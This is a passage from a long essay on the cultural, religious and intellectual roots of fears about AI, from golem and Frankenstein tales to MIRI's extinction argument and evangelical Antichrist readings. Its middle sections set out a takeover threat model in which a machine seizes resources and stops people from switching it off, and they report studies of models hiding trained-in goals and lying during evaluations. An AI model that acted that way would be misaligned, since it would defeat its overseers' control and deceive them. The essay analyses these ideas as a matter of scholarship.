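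"The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is the clearest case of literal obedience, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, later used it to explain the danger of automation. It is also closer than any tale of revolt to the usual warning about misaligned AI, although that warning includes no one who can return, as the sorcerer does, and stop the harm.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) replaced magic with science. Victor Frankenstein, a student of chemistry and anatomy, brings a body to life and runs away from it in disgust. The creature is gentle at first but turns to murder after everyone it approaches rejects it. It demands a mate, and Victor begins to make one, then destroys her because he fears the pair would breed "a race of devils" and endanger the human species.

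Readers disagree about what Victor did wrong. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, Shelley called it frightful to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world". The Aberystwyth University commentary quotes this line in support of the moral that people who rival God deserve to die. It also reports the political theorist Langdon Winner's reading, in which Victor accepts responsibility for his creation too late. The plot fits Winner's reading better, since the killing starts only after Victor abandons the creature, but readers who know the story mainly by reputation are likely to remember the blasphemy.

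### *R.U.R.* and the golem

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) premiered in Prague on January 25, 1921, according to The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011). Its robots are biological and look human. Blackbird (2022) recounts that Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for forced labor.

Čapek gave the robots two inventors with different motives. In an interview quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, he explained that old Rossum wants "to prove God to be unnecessary and absurd", while young Rossum has no interest in metaphysics and only wants to manufacture. The factory ruins humanity. Its robots rise up and kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, who can't work out how to make more of them. In the last scene he finds two robots willing to die for each other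 and recognizes them as a new Adam and Eve. So *R.U.R.* contains both the theological warning and the slave revolt, and the revolt drives the plot.

In 1935 Čapek remarked that *R.U.R.* was really the legend of the golem in modern form. Kniznice.cz prints the remark in Czech, and the Czech Center gives it in English. In the Prague version of the legend, Rabbi Löw's clay figure protects the ghetto until it flies into a rage and he has to destroy it. By the end of the 1910s Prague readers had golem stories by Alois Jirásek and Gustav Meyrink, and a successful golem film had come out in 1914. This is better evidence of transmission than anyone has produced for Moravec, because Čapek himself named a source that was available to him. But he made the remark some fifteen years after he wrote the play, so he may have noticed the likeness only afterwards. The remark also doesn't establish how old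 the dangerous golem is, and so how old a tradition Čapek inherited.

According to the historian Dustin Abnet, quoted in a post on (Roughly) Daily, the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s was about white men regaining their authority over robots. The post likens the fear of a robot rebellion to the fear of slave rebellion before the Civil War. If the comparison is right, the American fear of a robot revolt comes partly from the country's history of slavery and not only from ancient myth.

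### Asimov's complaint

Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories in 1940, gave the fear its best-known name, the "Frankenstein complex". His characters use it to mean an irrational fear that robots will turn on the people who make them. Robohub's *The Original I, Robot Had a Frankenstein Complex* traces the name to Asimov's response to stories by Eando Binder about Adam Link, an innocent robot who finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and realizes why people treat him so badly. Asimov's remedy for this fear was the Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders that don't conflict with that, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws.

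Asimov complained that in the usual plot a robot destroyed its creator for no reason except to repeat "the crime and punishment of Faust". In *A Question of Responsibility*, he says his own robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He thought writers had attached a religious offense to a piece of equipment. Engineers fit safeguards to dangerous equipment, and he saw no reason they wouldn't do the same with robots. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* calls his account of himself as a pioneer "a trifle disingenuous", and Binder's sympathetic robot had appeared in print first.

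Asimov's objection works against the theological warning but not the warning about literal obedience, which he used in many of his own plots. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated man tells a robot to lose itself, and it hides among dozens of identical robots. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the Laws a storytelling device and adds, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" By calling the fear a "complex", Asimov also assumed that the safeguards would work, which he needed to show.

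### Hopes and fears in 300 works

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, and fear that they will lose their identity. They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will fulfil their desires, and fear that humans will no longer need one another. They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will rise against them. In each pair, the hope depends on people keeping control of the technology, and the fear comes true if they lose it.

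Revolt is only one of the four fears, and each fear comes with a hope, which counts against the idea that Western stories teach only dread. But there is no complete list of stories about AI to sample at random, so a collection like this one depends on its compilers' judgment. It can show which themes recur and how they fit together, but not how many people believe any of them. A forgotten short story counts as one work, just as *The Terminator* does, despite the film's vastly larger audience. Storytellers also need conflict, so they would write about disasters even if neither they nor their readers expected any.

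*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) describes a survey in which Cave and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom about eight such narratives. A strong majority of the narratives drew more concern than excitement. Only half of the eight are fears, so even some of the hopes must have worried people. In the United States, only 19 percent of respondents to a 2016 CBS News poll had seen none of several films about AI, so most had had the chance to absorb such stories. But an analysis of *The New York Times* found its coverage of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, so people were getting cheerful accounts as well.

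### Tests on audiences

If stories cause the fear, exposure to them should change what people think of AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested this on a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. All participants read a definition of AI, and some also read a sentence about its benefits, one about its dangers (it "could spell the end of humanity"), or both. They saw either no picture or pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots, or the murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

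On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 among people who read only about dangers and 2.59 among those who read only about benefits. Neither figure differed significantly from the average of 2.50 among people who read neither sentence. The pictures made no difference by themselves but mattered a little in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read about the dangers. A single picture is a weak substitute for years of watching films, but it should at least have reminded people of films they already knew.

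Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, looked at longer exposure to science fiction in the same sample. Asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11 percent mentioned science fiction and 13 percent mentioned some danger, but only 56 people, about 3 percent, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Six months later the researchers questioned 1,205 of them again. The amount of science fiction people watched did not by itself predict whether they had mentioned dangers or whether their support for AI had changed. But support tended to fall among people who watched a lot of it and often talked about technology, and to rise among those who watched a lot of it and followed technology news.

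According to a summary of the same survey from the University of Delaware, 67 percent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 percent of people who watched no science fiction. Perhaps people who like technology also like films about it, including those in which it destroys humanity.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found a link between films and fear, but only among fans. They write in Good Authority that they asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science fiction films they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, as a reminder of the films. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen many such films were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition among the most devoted fans. Most respondents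 who explained their opposition gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned fiction.

Interviews suggest that stories shape what people picture more than what they believe. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after, and excluded anyone studying science or engineering. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven referred to it anyway, and one student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Yet only two thought such films highly realistic, while six thought them entirely unrealistic. Most saw a grain of truth that filmmakers had exaggerated, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. They could describe a terrible future in detail but struggled to describe a good one. Students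 in Budapest don't represent the whole West, but the finding explains how people can mention the Terminator so often when it has so little effect in surveys.

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film. Campaigners have some reason to worry about this. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

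Open argument appears to move people more. In March 2026 Harvard University hosted a talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the size of the change is weak evidence about the general public. Still, the audience as a whole became more worried after hearing the case for the danger at length, without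 the help of a film.

### Tales without a revolt

Most of the older tales don't contain a revolt, so they are a poor source for the fear of one. Talos dies guarding Crete, Pandora carries out her maker's plan, and the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" keeps fetching water. The Wheel (2023) points out that older fiction and myth include good made beings that serve people, though some are hard to control. The New Atlantis adds that before *R.U.R.*, artificial humans did their damage on a small scale. Modern fiction is also more varied than its critics assume. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) asked why the robot uprising had become the standard image when film and television offered so many others, and suspected it was because people were already uneasy about machines that kill.

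Defenders of the view can reply that a story needn't contain a revolt to teach people that control fails. LaGrandeur found that in early modern literature, the pleasure of extending one's powers through artificial servants came with an anxiety about being displaced by them. His chapter in *AI Narratives*, edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon, is about the "artificial slaves" of the Renaissance. Many current warnings about AI don't involve a revolt either. For example, a misaligned machine that covers the land with factories resembles Goethe's broom more than Čapek's robots.

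The reply keeps a role for the old tales but greatly weakens the claim about their influence. People can learn from fire, floods and hired armies that powerful things get out of control, without knowing any stories about Hephaestus. In these tales, the more specific fear that made beings might replace humanity goes back only to Victor Frankenstein's worry about a race of devils. Čapek staged such a replacement a century later, when factories were already producing goods by the million.

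## The view that machine catastrophe is a modern idea

Humanity survives the end of the world in Revelation, but not in the ending of *AI 2027* where machines release biological weapons. Defenders of a third view think this difference undermines the search for religious roots. They argue that hardly anyone in the West could imagine human extinction until two or three centuries ago, and that the reasons for expecting machines to cause it come from evolutionary biology and computing.

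### Moynihan on apocalypse and extinction

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, treats apocalypse and extinction as opposites. In *X-Risk* (2020), he argues that the modern concern with extinction isn't a secular version of religious prophecy. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because God punishes the wicked, rewards the faithful and gives history a point. Extinction ends that order with nothing fulfilled. The only beings who care about justice die out, and the physical universe continues with no tendency to restore what they valued. In a later essay, *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he writes that apocalypse secures "a sense of an ending" while extinction brings "only the ending of sense".

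Ancient writers described the destruction of whole peoples and worlds, but they generally accepted the principle of plenitude, which holds that every real possibility comes about sooner or later. On this view, anything that has existed is possible, so if it perishes, it will eventually return. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, gives Plato and Lucretius as examples. Plato wrote of cataclysms that had wiped out earlier peoples, but as part of an eternal cycle. Lucretius wrote that humankind could perish, but also that time makes good every loss. Even after Copernicus, when astronomers came to accept that planets and suns could be destroyed, most educated people supposed that other planets had inhabitants much like us, so losing one world didn't threaten everything of value.

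Three sciences undermined this confidence, according to Moynihan's article *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020). Geology showed that species vanish. Naturalists in the 1740s puzzled over reports of enormous bones from Siberia and America, and by 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. Through demography, people came to think of humanity as a single population, and in 1721 Montesquieu imagined it dying out through infertility. Probability theory let them reason about disasters that had never happened. In 1773, Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would hit the earth.

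In the 1770s the philosopher Baron d'Holbach concluded that if the earth were destroyed, our species would disappear irreversibly with it. Mary Shelley turned the idea into fiction in *The Last Man* (1826), eight years after *Frankenstein*. In the novel, a plague kills humanity and the rest of nature carries on. In the Futures Podcast episode *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan said that people began to fear extinction from natural causes in about 1750, but that the fear of causing it themselves gathered momentum only around 1900.

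These dated documents are the kind of evidence that a claim about the history of an idea requires, but the same timeline also includes theologians. Around 1100 the Persian theologian Al-Ghazali developed ways to reason about what is logically possible, whether or not anyone has experienced it. Two centuries later William of Ockham and others imagined a world without human minds to explore what God could have created. Although they were sure that God would never create such a world, they showed how to think about one.

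The idea of extinction could still have come from the idea of apocalypse, even though the two differ. The story in Revelation without God, the judgement and the new world would look a lot like extinction. Moynihan now grants that religious expectations have left traces in debates about AI, though he still regards extinction as a distinct and modern idea.

### Torres on why Christians did not expect extinction

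Émile Torres, a philosopher and intellectual historian, gives Christianity a larger role, but as an obstacle to the idea. The opening chapter of *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) is titled "An Apocalypse Without Kingdom". *We're all gonna die!* (Torres, 2023), published in Salon, summarizes the history and distinguishes extinction in a weak sense, which is temporary, from extinction in a strong sense, which is permanent. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed in the weak kind. He inferred from marine fossils found on dry land in Malta and Paros that the earth alternates between wet and dry phases, and he believed that each wet phase kills everyone and that humans reappear when the land dries out.

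Torres argues that Christianity then made even temporary extinction almost unthinkable. Christians believed that every human being is immortal, and if humanity is just the sum of all humans, it must be immortal too. They also believed that humanity was essential to God's plan, because without people God could neither reward the righteous nor punish the wicked, and the injustices of this world would never be put right. Torres suggests that asking a medieval Christian whether humanity could go extinct would have been like asking whether a circle could have corners.

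In Torres's account, the idea of permanent extinction spread in the nineteenth century because educated people began to lose their faith, which made it conceivable, just as physicists gave them a credible reason to expect it. The second law of thermodynamics, discovered in the 1850s, implies that the sun will burn out and the universe will run down into a lifeless state. Earlier writers had imagined disasters. In one of Edgar Allan Poe's stories, for example, a passing comet strips the nitrogen from the air, and the remaining oxygen catches fire. But few readers took such disasters seriously.

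The two historians disagree somewhat about dates. D'Holbach described permanent extinction about 80 years before the second law of thermodynamics, and Shelley's novel came out about 25 years before it. But d'Holbach was an outspoken atheist, so he fits Torres's explanation even though he is too early for the dates. The harder problem is that religious doubt and the new physics spread in the same decades and among the same people, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

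The history of nuclear weapons helps separate the effect of losing faith from the effect of new evidence. According to Torres, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 made few people think of extinction. Most thought the new bombs could ruin civilization but that some people would survive. Then, in 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, Castle Bravo, was 2.5 times as powerful as its designers had expected, and its fallout reached North America, India, Europe and Australia. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell told a radio audience of about eight million that a war with many such bombs would bring "universal death". Religious belief had not changed much in nine years, but people had learned how far radioactive dust could spread. Loss of faith may have made it possible to fear extinction, but in this case the evidence determined when people began to fear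 it.

### Torres as a critic of the AI movement

Torres is also one of the best-known critics who describe the AI movement as a kind of religion. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks that they believe drive the race to build human-level AI: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes Torres's path from an evangelical upbringing to transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", and then away from transhumanism. Torres compares the singularity to the rapture, and freezing one's body after death to the hope of resurrection.

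The claim that extinction is a secular idea is consistent with the criticism that the people who talk about it most belong to a secular religion. Torres's history is about the idea of extinction, whereas the criticism is mainly about the movement's hopes of immortality, an end to suffering and a civilization spread across the galaxies. People with religion-like hopes can still be in real danger from what they are building, and Torres thinks that they and everyone else are. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres therefore shares the movement's fear but rejects its hope as a mirage. Torres also sees a resemblance to the last judgement in the movement's visions of disaster, but that comparison is about how its members picture the danger.

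Others doubt that the seven outlooks belong together. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the concept "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many of Brennan's friends expect it to kill everyone or make them immortal. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* adds that an effective altruist can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without being a transhumanist. Such people exist, so the arguments can evidently persuade someone without transhumanist hopes.

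### Butler, Turing and Good

The oldest of these arguments appeared in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was the young Samuel Butler, who was joking but may have half meant it. He observed that machines had developed from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal had evolved. People choose which machines to keep and improve, and this acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things, but faster. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which, Butler wrote, "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that humans were creating their own successors.

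In his 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines", Samuel Butler thought machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs. They would treat people well rather than wipe them out, because machines couldn't reproduce without human help. He admitted that this protection might not last, since people were already using machines to build machines. He ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, the human race is already enslaved.

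Butler did use religious language. He writes of the machines that "sin, shame, and sorrow will have no place among them", which is close to Revelation's promise of a new earth. A few lines later he quotes Hamlet's complaints about the insolence of office, but his argument depends on neither source. He took his reasoning from Darwin, and in a footnote he even treats the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ.

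Butler expanded the letter into part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In about 1951, Alan Turing gave a lecture to a society in Manchester called *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. He said that machines wouldn't die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once machine thinking had started. In the passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he named *Erewhon* as the book in which this happens. This is unusually good evidence of where a founder of the field found the image of a machine takeover, because Turing mentioned Butler in the lecture itself, whereas Čapek's remark about the golem came late.

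I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, explained how the machines might get so far ahead. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. This could lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He wrote that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings", an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem.

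In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a collection, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times more, but giving it the potential of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. To readers who objected that a machine can't have motives, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had one.

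Good's best-known version, from 1965, calls the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention that people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that most people who quote the line leave out its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. In a biographical note he wrote in 1998, at the age of 82, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He still held his theory of an intelligence explosion, but he now thought competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

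### The premises of the modern argument

By the end of the twentieth century, the argument no longer depended on machines seeking power for its own sake. In 2000 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, suggested that a machine told to solve a hard mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone as a side effect. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and said the danger was that an AI could use scarce resources that people need.

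Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought this argument to a wide public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the same organization, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a review in Lawfare, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on earth will die. The book has drawn complaints about its reasoning even from people familiar with the subject. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds it full of "premises that aren't fully explained". MIRI's own summary, *The Problem*, lays out the steps more plainly, and together with the book it gives roughly this argument:

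1. Machines can become far more capable than people in science, planning and war.
2. A machine that can carry out long and difficult projects will pursue goals persistently.
3. Developers don't know how to give such a machine the goals they intend.
4. A machine with almost any other goal will do better if it takes control of resources and stops people from interfering.
5. People could not defeat such a machine, and they would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

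MIRI supports the claim about capability by comparing brains with computers. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The human birth canal limits the size of the brain, but engineers can often enlarge a computer by connecting more chips. MIRI also cites the program AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days. Go has fixed rules and the world doesn't, so this result doesn't prove that a machine could outdo people at everything. But the argument involves no religious assumption. Someone who believes that thought requires an immaterial soul would have more reason than an atheist to doubt the claim.

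MIRI defines goal-oriented behavior as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, whatever the machine feels or doesn't feel, so the claim about goals doesn't attribute a will to machines. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which never eases off out of mercy and changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. This definition is a more careful version of Good's answer about the homing missile.

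The third step concerns training. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well in tests. They don't write its goals line by line, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call modern AI systems "grown, not crafted". MIRI compares the result to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but it produced people who crave sugar and fat, which once indicated good food and are now common in junk food. In the same way, training might produce a machine with a goal that is merely associated with what its developers rewarded.

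MIRI uses two pieces of folklore as illustrations, though its reasoning doesn't depend on them. The saying "be careful what you wish for" illustrates a machine with a badly chosen goal, and a summoned demon that disobeys illustrates a machine with a goal nobody chose. MIRI thinks the wish is less relevant, because developers can't yet give a machine even a badly worded wish. Goethe's obedient broom is therefore not a close match for what MIRI fears most.

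MIRI cites a January 2024 paper in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model did not reveal them during evaluations and calculated, incompetently, when to lie. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported similar behavior in OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The Anthropic researchers had planted the instructions themselves, so the result shows that tests can miss a hidden aim, but not that one will arise by accident. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, however, offers some evidence that training does make some behavior reliable, since an AI gives the right answer to two plus two every time. The reviewer finished the book as unsure as before about whether developers could safely shape what a superintelligence wants.

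The argument's fourth step departs furthest from scripture. A machine is more likely to achieve any goal if nobody switches it off or changes that goal, and if it has more energy and materials. It could kill people as a side effect of using up the oxygen or producing too much heat. This step requires that great intelligence can exist without goodness, which a believer in a morally ordered universe might find hard to accept. Butler assumed the opposite when he gave his machines perfect self-control and no evil passions. Here the modern argument depends on the change Moynihan describes, in which people stopped expecting the universe to protect what they value.

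The claim that people would lose requires only that the machine have a large advantage, not unlimited power like God's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a modern army fighting one from the 1800s, and The Argument's reviewer compares it to a parent against a five-year-old who is planning to steal ice cream. The claim that there would be no second chance rests on the ordinary point that engineers improve things by watching them fail, which they can't do if the first serious failure kills them.

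None of the five steps needs a religious premise, but they could still be false. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't act soon, while Geoffrey Hinton has given figures of 10 percent and of more than 50 percent. Nobody has a formula for deriving such numbers from the premises. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the AI company Mechanize, complains that the book relies on parables and presents no theory that data could refute. Mechanize has an interest in the answer, but it is right that no one could observe human extinction and report it. The separate steps are easier to test. For example, MIRI predicts that AI systems will look more goal-directed as they get better at long tasks, and says that OpenAI's o1 acted more tenaciously than earlier models. Systems that could handle very long projects and still let people interrupt and redirect them without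 resistance would be evidence against MIRI's view.

### A superintelligence that only answers questions

Many people who accept that a hostile superintelligence would win still doubt that anyone has to build one with goals of its own. They imagine a much better chatbot that would explain how to cure cancer or produce cheap energy and then wait for the next question. The Argument's reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about this possibility, and faults them for barely discussing it. If such a machine is possible, the second step fails, and the danger in the fourth step mostly disappears.

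MIRI replies that solving hard problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. To find a cure for cancer, a machine would have to make a plan, notice when an experiment failed, work around the obstacle and keep going, which is the persistence that MIRI worries about. The reviewer partly agrees. An AI sometimes has to plan its research and recover from errors even to answer a question in a browser, and companies are building agents that act on their own because customers want them.

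The reply is stronger as a prediction about companies than as a claim about what is possible. Stockfish is relentless within a game of chess, but it does nothing to prevent anyone from closing the program. Persistence within a task doesn't obviously lead to a desire to control everything that might affect the task, and MIRI's examples don't show how it would. Whether it does depends on how training works, which researchers can study.

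Good had proposed something like the question-answering machine in his 1962 chapter. He wanted there eventually to be only one "futuristic oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the Americans and the Russians each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together.

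## The view of believers who see AI in biblical prophecy

I. J. Good meant his single oracle under United Nations control as a safeguard. Many American evangelicals would find it alarming because they expect an evil ruler to bring the whole world under one authority before Christ returns. Their fear is still openly religious. They read parts of the Bible as a forecast, and some think they recognize AI in it.

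### The image, the mark and the Antichrist

These believers most often cite the thirteenth chapter of Revelation. A beast with seven heads and ten horns rises from the sea and rules every nation for forty-two months, the same three and a half years as in Daniel. A second beast comes up from the land and performs wonders to make people worship the first. It tells them to make an image of the first beast, then gives the image breath so that it speaks. Anyone who refuses to worship the image is killed. The second beast also makes everyone take a mark on the right hand or forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it. The mark is the first beast's name or its number, 666.

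Many Christians read this as metaphor, or as a coded account of how Rome persecuted the early church. Those who read it as a forecast have to explain how a statue could talk and a ruler could control every purchase on earth. Chatbots and digital payments make both much easier to imagine than they were a century ago.

The word "antichrist" comes from the letters of John, not Revelation. The letters say that many antichrists have already come, and apply the word to people who deny that Jesus is the Christ. Later Christians combined the antichrist with Revelation's beast and with the "man of lawlessness" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, who sits in the temple and declares himself God. Paul adds that something is holding this man back for now, which theologians call the *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer". His first letter to the same church warns that sudden destruction will come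 while people are saying "peace and safety".

These believers also often cite older passages. In Genesis, people who share one language build a tower at Babel to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. The Ten Commandments forbid the worship of images, and Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths but cannot speak. That criticism would not apply to the image in Revelation, which can speak.

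Believers who see AI in the Book of Revelation mostly fear deception and control, because its beast needs living subjects to worship it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, fear extinction.

### Sermons about AI

The BBC reported in September 2026 that many prominent American Christians were discussing whether AI could bring about the end of the world. According to the version Oslobođenje republished as *Ljudi koji veruju da je veštačka inteligencija Antihrist* (2026), Philip Anthony Mitchell, an influential pastor in Atlanta, predicted more than a year earlier that AI would play a large part in it. Greg Laurie, a megachurch leader, considers this very possible. Mike Signorelli told a podcast audience that AI is an integral part of how the world gets to the Antichrist. All three accept that people can also use AI for good.

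Believers who see AI in biblical prophecy disagree about which character it is. Some say it is the second beast, the "false prophet" who deceives people into worshipping the Antichrist, and others say it is the Antichrist himself. A pastor quoted by the Universal Life Church instead calls AI "the system that the beast will use to rule the world" and sees AI brain implants as a sign of the mark of the beast. His practical worry is privacy. The St. Elisabeth Convent (2023), an Orthodox community in Minsk, rejects the idea that a program could be the Antichrist, because the Church Fathers, the early theologians whose readings Orthodox Christians treat as authoritative, always understood him to be a human being.

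A writer in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now (2026) has become convinced that chatbots can occasionally be a channel for evil powers, "even a kind of high-tech Ouija board". This religious fear has little to do with prophecy, but medieval Christians had the same suspicion about the brazen heads.

In *AI Has a God Problem* (October 2026), Tim Higgins of *The Wall Street Journal* describes a sermon at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. The pastor, Joseph Hutchinson, begins with Revelation and warns the congregation that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson, who is 74 and has preached for about fifty years, told Higgins that his congregation of about 150 is more anxious about AI than it has been about anything else in that time, including wars and the economy.

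News reports about a few pastors don't establish how common such preaching is. The best figures come from a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults, in which nearly 40 percent said that humanity is living in the end times. The figure was 47 percent among Christians overall, 63 percent among evangelical Protestants and 27 percent among Catholics. Pew did not ask about AI, so its figures show only how many people might be ready to fit a new technology into prophecy.

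Americans have read many other things into Revelation. Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University, told the BBC that his grandmother thought Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. Pugh dates the modern habit to the upheavals of the 1960s and to Hal Lindsey's bestseller, after which believers fitted every disturbance into the prophecy. They saw the Soviet Union as the Antichrist during the Cold War, and some Christians gave Islam that role after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This record counts heavily against any claim that Revelation foretells AI in particular. Since readers have matched the same chapter to Roosevelt, communism and Islam, its fit with AI is no evidence that its author foresaw computers.

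### Thiel's reversal

Peter Thiel also expects the Antichrist, but he thinks the people who warn about AI are preparing the way for him. Thiel is a billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and took them to Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026.

Thiel grants that the danger is real. Fauria quotes him as saying that modern technology has "an apocalyptic dimension" and that it would be strange not to relate this to the Bible. He argues that people who fear a catastrophe will want protection, and that only a worldwide authority could promise it because nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI can cross any border. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, read Thiel a passage in which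 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls for "effective global governance" against such threats. Thiel thinks a government that could stop dangerous research everywhere would be the tyranny that scripture warns about. He therefore treats the atomic-age slogan "one world or none" and the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon as secular and religious versions of the same question.

Thiel thinks fear of extinction also fills a "plot hole" in two works of fiction about the Antichrist, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the world submits to one man, but neither work convincingly explains why.

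Thiel and Sam Wolfe published the argument in two essays in *First Things*, a conservative religious magazine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, summarizes how the second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist" (July 2026), portrays the Antichrist: a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics and uses the risk of disaster to justify sweeping powers. He absorbs Christianity rather than persecuting it. Thiel and Wolfe take much of this from Solovyov's 1900 story, whose Antichrist says that Christ brought the sword and that he himself will bring peace. Their modern example is the Catholic theologian Hans Küng, who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. They compare his aim with the "peace and safety" in Paul's letter.

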